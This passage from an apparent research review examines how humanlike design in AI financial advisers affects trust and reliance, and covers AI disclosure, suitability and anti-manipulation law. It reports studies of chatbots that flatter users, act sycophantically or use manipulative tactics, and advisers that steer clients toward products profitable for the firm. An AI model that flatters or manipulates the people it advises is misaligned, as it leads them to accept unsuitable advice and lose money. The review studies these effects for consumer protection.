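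Crolic and colleagues explain the penalty through expectations. People expected more from Jamie than from the other chatbot, so Jamie disappointed them more when both performed equally well. In this explanation, angry people are also readier to punish whoever let them down. The statistical evidence for it is weak. Jamie lowered angry customers' intention to buy by 0.84 points, but the estimated effect through expectations was only 0.07 points.

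In a final, more direct test of the explanation, Crolic and colleagues warned some of 302 angry participants that the chatbot might not cope, adding "please don't get your hopes too high". Those participants expected about as little from the humanlike Jamie as from the plain version (3.73 and 3.83), and the researchers report that the penalty for seeming human disappeared. The American Marketing Association's *When Humanlike Chatbots Miss the Mark in Customer Service Interactions* (2021) accordingly suggests that companies play down what such chatbots can do.

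The researchers also analysed 461,689 real chats with a mobile phone company's chatbot, a cartoon woman with a name and a list of likes and dislikes. Every customer met the same character, so the researchers used how often a customer typed her name as a sign of treating her as human. Customers who typed her name more often gave lower ratings, but only among customers who used angry words.

The chat data support the experiments only weakly. Customers rated just 7.5% of the chats, and an angry customer who types the chatbot's name may be using it sarcastically rather than to be friendly. One of the reported results is also impossible as described. It concerns customers whose share of angry words was one standard deviation below average, but the average was 0.064 and the standard deviation was 1.706, so their share would have to be negative.

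### Which reaction to expect

These findings can both be right because the situations were very different. De Visser and colleagues' participants received a series of recommendations that slowly got worse, and the question was how long they would keep trusting them. Crolic and colleagues' angry customers had a single chat about one problem they wanted solved, then judged the chatbot or the company.

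An investor whose portfolio lags slightly behind a suitable one every year is therefore more likely to be too patient with a humanlike adviser. The shortfall is never dramatic, and she can't easily tell whether it comes from poor advice or chance. A client who is already angry about a missing transfer when he opens the chat is more likely to blame a humanlike adviser too much. After a market crash, many clients will be frightened rather than angry, and in the phone company's data, anxious language didn't show the pattern that angry language did.

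The studies also use different measures. A client could give her bank a one-star rating and still leave her money in the portfolio its software chose. Anger at a humanlike adviser won't necessarily make her more careful about its next recommendation.

### Losses in financial advice

Research on investors gives only limited help in choosing between the two predictions. Szeli's student thesis at least measured a decision, by asking people whether to hold or sell a falling portfolio. The portfolio began at €10,000, and 62% of the 258 respondents never sold it. At any given point, people were 2.9 times as likely to sell when the manager was an algorithm called Charles as when it was a human called Charles, and 2.1 times as likely when it was an unnamed algorithm.

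The name therefore seems to have made people less patient with the algorithm, contrary to the cushioning prediction. But the margins of error for the two figures overlap widely (1.5 to 5.7 and 1.1 to 3.9). Across the whole sample, the effect of a name did not differ significantly between algorithms and humans. Szeli got a significant result by entering every respondent's data twice, which adds no information. Since the simulated portfolio kept falling, those who sold early did better, though they couldn't have known they would.

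By contrast, Hodge and colleagues had earlier found that reliance fell most for the less humanlike robo-adviser after it underperformed, but people had relied on that adviser more to begin with.

*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025) tracked trust over three rounds of advice among 294 South Koreans who had invested in funds. Some believed the advice came from human experts, and others believed it came from an AI robo-adviser. In the second round, some participants learned that their recommended fund had lost money. Their trust fell sharply compared with that of participants who continued to receive good results.

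In Han and Ko's experiment, a loss reduced trust in the AI and the human adviser by amounts that did not differ significantly. This doesn't support their claim that AI advisers suffer from "heightened error sensitivity" compared with people. They also didn't vary how human the AI seemed, so the experiment can't show whether a more humanlike robo-adviser would have kept more trust.

Han and Ko call the recommendation inaccurate, but participants saw only that the fund had a negative return, and it could have been a sound choice in a bad year. People with more financial knowledge changed their trust slightly more from round to round. Han and Ko treat this as a sign of better judgement, but investors who react strongly to one loss are often judging poorly.

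Most research in this area doesn't follow people to the point where the advice has failed. Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral (2026) found in their review, *Trust in Human–AI Collaboration in Finance*, that surveys dominate the field and that experiments and long-term studies are scarce. Clients surveyed about whether they would forgive an adviser may not know until they have lost money.

### When an AI corrects a human adviser

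Banks can also keep a human adviser and use AI to check the advice. An experiment outside finance suggests that clients mostly notice the adviser's mistake rather than value the check.

In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played a student planning a course schedule with a human adviser. Depending on the version, the adviser worked alone, could ask an AI assistant to check the schedule, or had the assistant monitor it automatically. For about half of the participants, the adviser initially missed an invalid course choice. The adviser or the AI later found the error, so every participant finished with a valid schedule.

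Participants still trusted the adviser much less after an error. On a scale from 1 to 100, they rated their trust in an adviser working alone at 63.9 after an error and 84.6 without one. When the adviser asked the AI to check, the ratings were 67.3 after an error and 83.3 without one. Trust in the AI assistant did not rise significantly when it caught a mistake, even though it was right every time.

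Participants were also less willing to return to an adviser who had made an error. On a 7-point scale, willingness was lower by about 2.0 points when the adviser worked alone, 1.2 when the adviser asked the AI to check and 0.6 when the AI monitored automatically. The differences between the arrangements were not statistically significant, so they are not firm evidence that automatic checking reduces this effect. However, with about 26 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

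Kim and colleagues suggest that people held the human responsible because the human was the one dealing with them. The study didn't ask participants who was responsible, so this is their interpretation. Participants also never saw the AI fail or explain its reasoning, and some may have seen it as little more than a spellchecker.

People lost trust over an error that did them no harm, which is awkward for oversight. Had nobody caught the mistake, the adviser would have kept the higher rating and the client would have had an invalid schedule. If bank clients react the same way, a bank that shows them its corrections will look less reliable than one that hides them or doesn't check at all.

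### Apologies, promises and explanations

Companies can try to win back trust through what the software says after a failure. Pareek and colleagues (2024) list three common strategies from research on robots: apologising, denying blame and promising to do better. Explaining what went wrong is another strategy.

An apology, like a kind tone, is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, and a promise to be more careful means nothing unless the system has changed. If such messages restore trust anyway, users may follow an adviser that is as unreliable as before.

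There is some evidence that humanlike trust repair can preserve trust an adviser has not earned. When de Visser and colleagues gave their agents humanlike ways of repairing trust, the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human largely disappeared, most likely because the repair behaviour helped the computer catch up. The advice was still deteriorating, so any trust this preserved was unearned. Kulms and Kopp's results give some reason to hope that people would still have judged each piece of advice on its quality.

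After the loss in their investment experiment, Han and Ko gave some participants an explanation of its causes, including a decline in biotech shares, global interest rates and the risk of concentrating money in one area. Trust averaged as follows on a 7-point scale.

| What participants experienced | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, then an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Loss, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |
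| No loss | 4.60 | 4.88 |

By the third round, trust had recovered almost equally well with and without an explanation, but Han and Ko report that explanations significantly improved recovery. Because the two groups began and ended so close together, that result must come mainly from the second round. If participants gave their second-round ratings before reading the explanation, as the procedure implies, it can't have caused the difference. If they gave them afterwards, the explanation reduced the initial fall in trust but made almost no difference one round later. Either way, another round without a failure seems to have restored trust about as well as the explanation did.

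An explanation can still be useful if it helps people judge later advice. The reference to concentration risk let participants check whether the next recommendation put too much money in one industry. The references to biotech shares and interest rates mainly attributed the loss to the market. That may have been true, but an adviser could say the same about almost any loss, including one caused by its own bad advice.

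The right response also depends on the kind of failure. Han and Ko draw on research into trust between people, which finds that failures of competence and failures of integrity need different remedies. If an adviser mistakenly uses an outdated tax limit, an honest explanation would tell the client which figures to check. But an adviser that steers her into expensive funds because they are profitable for the bank may be working as the bank intended. A warm apology for the "error" would then mislead her again by suggesting that the bank had wanted her to pay less.

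## Design choices that help users check advice

A design change that leads people to reject more bad advice may also lead them to reject more good advice. The most useful experiments therefore report how often people follow each kind. Few of these experiments involve money, so applying their results to financial advisers is partly guesswork.

### Removing humanlike features

Removing a chatbot's name and portrait is easy, but there is little evidence that it would do much to stop users from trusting the software as they would trust a person. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, the name hardly affected how human the adviser seemed, and studies of named robo-advisers have found conflicting results on whether a name raises or lowers reliance.

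The evidence on cheerful chatbots is better. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard factual questions and a chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Participants could search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Half the participants used a neutral chatbot, while the other half saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a closing offer to explore the topic further.

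Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot's warm manner roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030). It also raised the odds of agreeing with a right answer by a factor of about 1.9, just short of significance (p = 0.057). Because the two effects are similar, warmth probably made people agree more with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. With effects of this size, someone who would accept 70% of a neutral chatbot's right answers and 50% of its wrong ones would accept about 82% and 67% from a warm one. The gap between the two rates would shrink only from 20 to 15 percentage points.

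These estimates also adjust for participants' trust in chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants gave those ratings after seeing the chatbot's answers, so its warmth may have influenced the ratings. Still, this is one of the few experiments that changed only the chatbot's manner and counted the wrong answers people accepted.

By contrast, students in Pak and colleagues' study were better at spotting false answers when the chatbot was polite. Both results could hold if politeness and enthusiasm have different effects. "Amazing question!" is flattery, and flattery was also associated with greater persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments. A firm could keep its chatbot polite without having it praise users.

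Firms can also stop software from claiming to have feelings. *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) lists ways to make generated text less humanlike, including removing text that suggests feelings, a sense of self or the ability to act physically. Only five of the 11 papers that proposed changes to a system's output had tested whether the changes made it seem less human. That is a much weaker test than whether users reject more bad advice. Removing claims of feeling might not reduce reliance, since Colombatto and colleagues found that people who attributed more feeling to ChatGPT were slightly less likely to follow its advice. The better reason to remove a statement like "I'm so worried about your savings" is that it misleads clients about what they are talking to.

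### Letting users choose the personality

Designers can also let users adjust a chatbot's personality. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, 60 people discussed stress, a nightmare and a leadership problem with a chatbot whose personality they could change using eight sliders. When they wanted information, 47% ended with a warm, lively partner and 38% with a calm assistant that was low on most traits except helpfulness.

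Participants rated their trust in this chatbot at 3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.57 for automation in general before the study. Nobody used the same chatbot without the sliders, so this difference doesn't show that the sliders increased trust. The chatbot also never gave deliberately wrong advice, so it's unclear whether higher trust was helpful or harmful.

One of the sliders controlled how subservient the adviser was. An investor who turned it up might get an adviser that agreed with her plan to put all her money into one company's shares. A safer version would let users change the tone but not how readily the adviser disagrees with them or mentions risks.

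### Notices and warnings

A notice that the adviser is an AI can correct users who think it is human, but few chatbot users think so. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the people who saw no label knew that they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of them mistakenly remembered seeing a label.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that a basic AI notice made no significant difference to what people thought of the system. Labels warning that the AI was sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with or flatter the user, reduced trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but had little effect on how far its advice swayed people. A basic AI notice costs firms almost nothing, and the law may require them to display one anyway.

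Telling users what the software is trying to do seems more useful. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that people were less persuaded when they knew the chatbot intended to persuade them, although about a fifth of those who saw this disclosure couldn't recall it afterwards. An equivalent for an investment adviser would be "We earn $300 more a year if you accept this portfolio". Hildebrand and Bergner's disclaimer, which had no significant effect, said only that an adviser "might be" programmed to serve the company.

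*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that shows users when an AI is using manipulative tactics. It reduced people's intention to rely on a manipulative agent by about half a standard deviation and their belief in the agent's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations. The reliance result measured stated intentions, not observed behaviour. The interface could also put people off good advice if it wrongly flagged an ordinary explanation of risk as manipulation. After dealing with the manipulative agent, participants trusted AI in general less, whether or not they had used the interface.

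A plain reminder to check the answer has produced mixed results. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared such a reminder with two more elaborate measures. About 400 people answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave their own answer, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. One version of the advice carried the reminder as a disclaimer, another highlighted the words with the highest model uncertainty, and a third gave the reasoning but left participants to work out the answer.

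The table shows how often people relied on advice that differed from their first answer. For the jars, people count as relying on the advice if they moved more than halfway towards it.

| Version | Logic: good advice | Logic: bad advice | Discrimination | Jars: good advice | Jars: bad advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 0.10 | 80% | 61% | 0.19 |
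| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.27 | 74% | 53% | 0.21 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.14 | 80% | 58% | 0.22 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.21 | 45% | 45% | 0.00 |

On the logic questions, the disclaimer was the only measure that significantly improved the balance between good and bad reliance (p = 0.04). It had no significant effect on that balance for the jars, and medical students in a study by Kıyak and colleagues ignored a similar message. A disclaimer is easy enough to keep, but a firm shouldn't count on it. People also stop noticing a message they have seen many times, which an experiment with four questions can't measure.

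### Stated uncertainty

An AI adviser could help users by marking its less certain answers as ones to check. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of 1,000 American AI users surveyed thought it important to know when a chatbot lacked confidence about financial planning.

People disagree about what confidence means. Of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the software had done her checking for her: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that."

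Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or medication. The researchers added a signal of high or low confidence to some versions, regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average, and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The average ratings for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so an uninformative label affected ratings as much as whether the answer was right. The experiment shows that a badly calibrated label would mislead people, but it can't show how much an accurate one would help.

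Showing more detail about a model's uncertainty doesn't necessarily help users check its advice. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, had 192 people answer eight difficult medical questions with a language model that was right about half of them. Highlighting uncertain words made people agree with the model more. A diagram showing the uncertainty of each step in the model's reasoning made them less likely to search the internet or open the links, perhaps because studying the diagram felt like checking. None of the displays reliably made people more accurate.

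Ordinary language has worked better. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which the phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal version was less effective. People who saw the first-person phrase on some answers got about 73% of the questions right, compared with 64% for people who saw the same answers without it. The phrase did not make them less accurate when the system was right. But they were less willing to use the system, and people without the AI did just as well (74%) because the AI was wrong half the time.

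First-person hedges are more effective than impersonal ones, which complicates the case for making software less humanlike. A bank that banned the word "I" would lose them. These hedges also help only if the adviser uses them more often when its answer is likely to be wrong. If it hedges every answer, users can't tell from the hedges which ones to check.

### Making the user decide first

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for steps that make people think before they accept advice, such as committing to their own answer first or considering why the advice might be wrong. Before showing a portfolio to a cautious heir with $40,000, an AI adviser could ask how large a loss she could bear. She could then check the recommendation against her answer.

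According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), in one-off decisions, forcing steps have reduced overreliance more reliably than explanations have. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three such steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* adds that nobody seems to have tested forcing steps against manipulation in longer conversations with an AI.

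Committing to an answer before getting advice is not enough by itself to keep users from relying on bad advice. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment did this, and those who received ordinary advice still relied on 56% of the bad advice about logic. Jones and colleagues' participants also answered before they talked to the adviser, and many changed correct answers they had felt sure of.

Leaving out the final answer makes people do more of the work, but it can have drawbacks. In the jar task, it cut reliance on good advice from 80% to 45%, and participants spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in earlier research, where people often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. A bank could require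 such steps for large or irreversible decisions and skip them for small ones, such as moving $50 into a savings account.

### Sources and figures that users can check

Links to sources have some of the best evidence for helping users tell correct advice from incorrect advice. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered obscure yes-or-no and two-choice questions with a language model's help. The model's answers came with an explanation, three sources, both or neither.

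| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.11 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.05 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.05 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.03 |

Without help, people agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, while explanations made them agree more with both. Even with sources, people accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

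Real chatbots may do worse because they may cite pages that don't support their claims, whereas the sources in this experiment existed, were relevant and were mostly accurate. Many participants also never opened a source (189 of 308). In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot's own links accounted for only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people visited. Checking seemed to be a habit there, since 82 people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who consulted another AI tool got more answers right, while visiting ordinary websites made no clear difference. But people chose where to look, so the choice of source may not have caused the difference in accuracy.

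Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted the chat itself to show the exact passage that supported a claim. This seems a sensible improvement, because people who would never open the link would still see the passage.

*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7% against 83.3%). Both findings suggest setting out figures so that errors are easy to see. OpenAI's sample savings plan could have listed each category's current spending, proposed cap and claimed saving in one row. Readers would then have had a good chance of noticing that the claimed savings were too large.

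### Fees, risk profiles and unrequested advice

The same principle supports showing fees and the client's risk profile beside the recommendation. For the heir, the display could read: "You asked to avoid large losses. This portfolio has 85% in stocks. If stocks fell by 30%, you would lose about $10,200. It costs $400 a year." She would not have to remember what she told the adviser or know what a cautious portfolio looks like.

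Chat users in Hildebrand and Bergner's study exceeded the share of active funds they had been told was ideal, so people don't always apply a standard they have been given. Showing them the standard at the moment of decision might be more effective, but there is little direct evidence that it would help.

The client's profile must also be accurate. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) tested language models with clients whose answers about risk changed from one occasion to the next. For clients under 40, the unwanted swing in the advice averaged 41.9 points when the models gave advice immediately, but 2.5 when they first asked one question about the client's current willingness to take risks and got a reply. The models still adjusted their advice when clients confirmed that their attitude had changed. The study tested the models, so it doesn't show whether real clients would notice a mistaken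 profile.

A bank should use software separate from the language model to calculate the display from the client's recorded answers and the fund's data. If the model generated both the recommendation and the display, a single misreading of the client could affect both, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

Unrequested advice can help people who wouldn't ask, and in Back and colleagues' trading game it removed the difference in trading between the humanlike and plain advisers. But bad advice then reaches everyone too. A bank could limit unrequested advice to simple warnings it can verify, such as an overdraft fee due on Friday.

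### Feedback on past accuracy

Feedback on accuracy affects trust much more than labels do. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants trusted a chatbot's right answers only 0.08 standard deviations more than its wrong ones before they learned whether the answer was correct. Afterwards the difference was 1.9 standard deviations, and the confidence label and source they had seen no longer mattered. Feedback also helped participants in Jones and colleagues' study resist an adviser that was always wrong.

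Investors can't judge from their returns how reliable the advice is until decades have passed, but a firm could have reviewers check whether its recommendations suited the clients who received them. If they checked 1,000 randomly chosen recommendations and found 30 unsuitable, the estimated error rate would be 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The firm could show this figure next to each recommendation. Clients would need some assurance that the reviewers were independent, and the reviews would cost money.

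A client can use an error rate to decide how carefully to check advice, but not to identify which recommendation is wrong. Jones and colleagues' participants often followed mistaken advice from a previously reliable adviser.

### The dispute over restricting humanlike design

Some researchers would limit humanlike features in general. In 2023 Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues argued that encouraging people to treat dialogue systems as human can lead to dangerous overreliance, and urged developers to take particular care with language that does this. Two years later Sandra Peter, Kai Riemer and Jevin West pointed out that telling people not to see software as human will achieve less as it becomes harder to distinguish from a person. Nearly everyone in the experiments on AI labels already knew what they were talking to, which suggests that information alone isn't enough. Limiting humanlike features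 would protect even users who never check the advice they get. Users would also lose little useful information without a warm tone, since it doesn't indicate the quality of the advice.

It is hard to decide which humanlike features to restrict. Saying "I'm not sure, but..." seems to help people catch mistakes, and politeness may help too. A ban on names and faces would be easier to enforce, but those are among the features with the least evidence of harm. The largest effect in the financial experiments came from replacing a form with a friendly chat, and a firm couldn't remove the part of that effect that comes from conversation itself without giving up the chat.

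Others hold that the risk depends on the user and the setting. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) links overreliance to a dislike of effortful thinking, a trusting disposition and differences in expertise. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no effect of humanlike design on behaviour in a trust game, and they oppose governing it the same way across cultures. On this view, a blanket limit would burden many people for whom a friendly manner is harmless or pleasant.

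But a bank usually doesn't know which of its clients dislike effortful thinking, and if it found out, it could use the knowledge to sell to them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* also notes that even people who aren't naturally trusting may accept advice unchecked when a task demands more time and thought than they can spare. Choosing a pension after a day at work is such a task for many people. The argument is stronger for adapting rules to the setting than to the individual, because a firm can easily apply stricter rules to pension transfers than to questions about opening hours.

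A third argument is that a friendly manner could help people who can't afford a human adviser. If it persuades someone to get help with her debts for the first time, the benefit could easily outweigh some loss of vigilance. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) asks whether language models could offer advice that is affordable, widely available, personal and good, a combination no existing source fully provides.

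The invented adviser's recommendations gained users an average of $24 with a plain manner and $22 with a humanlike one. With one recommendation each, 100 users of the plain version would gain $2,400 in total. The humanlike version would need at least 110 users, or 10% more, to match that total, assuming the additional users would otherwise have gained nothing.

The argument depends on whether a cheerful manner attracts those extra users, and there is little evidence that it does. Participants in Back and colleagues' study asked the humanlike adviser for advice less often, though typing may have put them off. Low cost, constant availability and freedom from embarrassment are reasons to use a chatbot even if it has no face.

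The design of a conversation also matters more than how easy it is to access. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) found in three studies that chatbots designed to correct financial misconceptions could do so durably. Talking to a chatbot told only to discuss a misconception worked no better than reflecting on it alone, and undirected conversations could entrench it. People also found a chatbot less credible when its answers were too basic for their level of financial knowledge. An adviser that oversimplifies to seem approachable may therefore fail to correct users' mistakes.

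The evidence supports limiting specific behaviours, such as flattery, more than it supports banning all humanlike features. But the evidence is weak enough that a good experiment in finance could change this conclusion.

### Redesigning a chat adviser

Suppose a bank uses a language model to ask clients about their finances and recommend a portfolio in a chat. The adviser is called Sophie, has a photograph of a smiling woman, and responds to each of the client's answers with a remark such as "Great choice!" The bank wants clients to reject more of the unsuitable portfolios without rejecting more of the suitable ones.

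| Feature | Decision | Confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name "Sophie" | Keep | Low | Studies of names conflict, and none shows that removing one improves discrimination |
| The photograph | Drop | Low | It tells clients nothing about the advice, but removing it may not change what they do |
| "Great choice!" and other praise | Drop | Moderate | Warmth increased agreement with wrong answers, and flattery went with persuasion |
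| Courteous, conversational tone | Keep | Low to moderate | Politeness helped students spot false answers in one experiment |
| Claims to feelings | Drop | High that they mislead, low that dropping them reduces reliance | The software has given no evidence of the concern it expresses |
| AI notice | Keep | High that it does little alone | Most users already know |
| Expressions of doubt | Add where errors are likely | Moderate | First-person doubt helped people reject wrong answers |
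| Supporting passages and checkable sums | Add | Moderate | Sources improved discrimination, and visible contradictions exposed some errors |
| Risk and fee display | Add | Low to moderate | It makes checking easier, but lacks a direct test |

Praise is the clearest candidate for removal. Sophie could replace "Great choice!" with "You've chosen to avoid large losses", which acknowledges the answer and lets the client correct it. The change keeps the conversation moving and has almost no drawbacks.

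The bank should also move the recommendation out of the chat and onto a separate page with the risk and fee display. In Hildebrand and Bergner's experiment, people who used a form accepted far fewer unsuitable portfolios than people who used a chat, so a page that looks more like a form might make users more cautious. This is a guess, because the whole process differed between the two groups, including the questions that came before the recommendation.

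Before opening that page for a large investment, Sophie could ask clients how much they could bear to lose. The bank would have to track how many gave up at this question, since those who leave without advice may still be making a mistake.

Nobody has tested these changes together, and they could interfere with one another. A page crowded with warnings, sources and figures might make clients skip all of them. The bank could test the combination by giving clients practice money and a mix of suitable and unsuitable portfolios, then counting how many of each they accept with the old and new versions of Sophie.

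## Legal duties of firms that offer humanlike advisers

A bank in the European Union, Britain or the United States can generally give its advice software a human name, face and manner. But the law imposes three kinds of duty on firms: to tell users that the adviser is an AI, to give advice that is suitable for them or loyal to their interests, and not to manipulate them.

| | Telling users it is an AI | Suitable or loyal advice | Manipulation |
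|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act, Article 50, since 2 August 2026 | MiFID II, for investment firms | AI Act, Article 5, since 2 February 2025 |
| United Kingdom | No general chatbot duty | Suitability rules and the Consumer Duty | Good faith and foreseeable harm, under the Consumer Duty |
| United States | Some state laws | Fiduciary duty of registered advisers | General bans on deceptive and unfair practices |

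### Telling users that the adviser is an AI

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a company that provides a chatbot must design it so that people learn, by their first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty also applies to companies based elsewhere if people in the EU use the system's output. Amendments in 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but not this duty, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

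Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the notice telling people that they are dealing with an AI is meant to help them avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust, as well as to keep them from mistaking the system for a human. The guidelines aren't binding, but they are detailed enough to apply to a bank's chat adviser that is named Sophie and has a smiling photograph.

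Sophie's bank could omit the notice only if it were obvious to a reasonably observant person that she was software. The Commission wants to limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" and rules it out for systems open to a public that includes vulnerable people. A human profile picture or a natural voice makes the exception even harder to claim. The bank must therefore tell clients that Sophie is software, even if nearly all of them already know. It can't meet this duty just by calling her an "assistant" or by including a line in the terms and conditions.

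One prominent notice is enough for most chatbots. For financial advice, the Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be needed because people are at greater risk of being misled. It also warns that people stop noticing banners they see too often, but it doesn't specify how many reminders are too many.

The duty to give notice covers only AI systems, and the Commission excludes simple rule-based replies. Hildebrand and Bergner's chat adviser followed a fixed script, so a bank that copied it might not owe its clients a notice. Yet among the financial experiments, that adviser produced the largest rise in acceptance of unsuitable portfolios.

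UBS made an animated double of its economist Daniel Kalt. If a bank used this double in the EU and clients could mistake it for genuine footage of Kalt, the bank would have to label it as a deepfake, but clients would still not learn whether Kalt had approved the words.

In the United States, duties to disclose the use of AI come mainly from state law. A 2018 California law prohibits using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to mislead them into a purchase or influence their vote. A 2025 Maine law requires businesses to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable consumer could think it was. Utah amended its law the same year to require people in licensed occupations to disclose their use of generative AI at the start of high-risk interactions, including those involving personalised financial advice.

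California's newer law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, exempts bots that a business uses only for customer service. A bank's adviser would probably qualify, but a general chatbot that people use for companionship as well as budgeting might not.

### Giving suitable or loyal advice

Under MiFID II, the EU directive on investment services, an investment firm must ask about a client's knowledge, finances, goals, risk tolerance and ability to bear losses before recommending an investment. The firm can recommend only investments that suit the client's answers, and it can't make a recommendation if it can't get this information.

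Switching from a form to a chat doesn't weaken this duty. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) defines robo-advice in its suitability guidelines as advice or portfolio management through "an automated or semi-automated system used as a client-facing tool", according to *REDLINE ESMA Guidelines 2018 vs. ESMA Sept 2022 Final Report Guidelines*. That definition covers both questionnaires and conversational advisers. ESMA (2024) confirmed that firms must still act in the client's best interest when they use AI with retail clients. It also expects a "heightened level of diligence" when firms use AI to give investment advice, according to CMS's *ESMA issues first formal guidance on use of AI*. Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA published guidance for firms using AI in investment services* explains that ESMA also expects firms to tell clients when they are dealing with a chatbot, so investment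 firms faced this expectation before Article 50 applied.

In Hildebrand and Bergner's Study 3, cautious investors received aggressive portfolios. An authorised firm that did this would break the suitability rules whether it used the form or the chat, even if its clients didn't notice. A suitability rule therefore protects people who trust too readily much better than a notice does. In the invented example of the plain and humanlike advisers, suppose such a rule raises the share of good advice from 80% to 95%. People who check less benefit more. Users of the plain adviser gain an extra $27 per recommendation, users of the humanlike one $43.50, and someone who accepts everything $60.

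British firms that give regulated advice have similar suitability rules. Since July 2023 they have also been subject to the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA) Consumer Duty, which requires them to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help retail customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA also expects firms to check whether customers understand their communications. If a bank's records showed that clients accept more unsuitable portfolios from a friendly chat than from a form, the bank would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable, even if every client had seen a notice that the adviser was an AI.

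The FCA has no plans to replace this system with special rules for AI, according to Grant Thornton's *Embedding Consumer Duty in an AI governance framework*. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible when software acts for them. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice, which could show firms how to apply a broad duty to a chatbot's tone.

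American investment advisers, including robo-advisers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. This duty consists of care, which includes giving suitable advice, and loyalty, which means not putting the adviser's interests first. In 2017, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance suggesting that robo-advisers meet the duty by explaining the limits of their algorithms, asking enough questions to support the advice, dealing with inconsistent answers and testing their software. The guidance suits advisers that work through a questionnaire, but it gives firms little help in deciding how friendly their software may be.

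The duty of loyalty often allows an adviser to keep a conflict of interest if it discloses the conflict fully and the client gives informed consent. But the SEC wrote in 2019 that telling clients an adviser "may" have a conflict is not adequate when the conflict already exists. The ineffective disclaimer in Hildebrand and Bergner's Study 4 has the same defect because it used the phrase "might be".

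Regulators can enforce the duty of loyalty effectively when they can trace the money. In 2022, three Charles Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, over a robo-adviser that kept part of clients' portfolios in cash. The SEC found that Schwab earned money by lending out this cash, even though its own analysis showed that holding it would lower clients' returns in most market conditions. The case concerned the portfolio and Schwab's disclosures about it, not how the software interacted with clients.

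In a 2023 report, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau estimated that about 37% of Americans had used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and noted that some of these chatbots had human names. It warned that banks could break existing law if a chatbot gave wrong information or failed to recognise a customer's dispute. The report created no new duties, and most of the chatbots it described were much simpler than today's.

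### The same pension question put to two advisers

Suppose a 61-year-old woman in Britain has £200,000 in a pension, mostly in bonds, and plans to withdraw £20,000 a year from the age of 63. She asks, "Should I move my pension into shares?" If she moved all of it and the stock market then fell by 30%, she would lose about £60,000, or three years of withdrawals.

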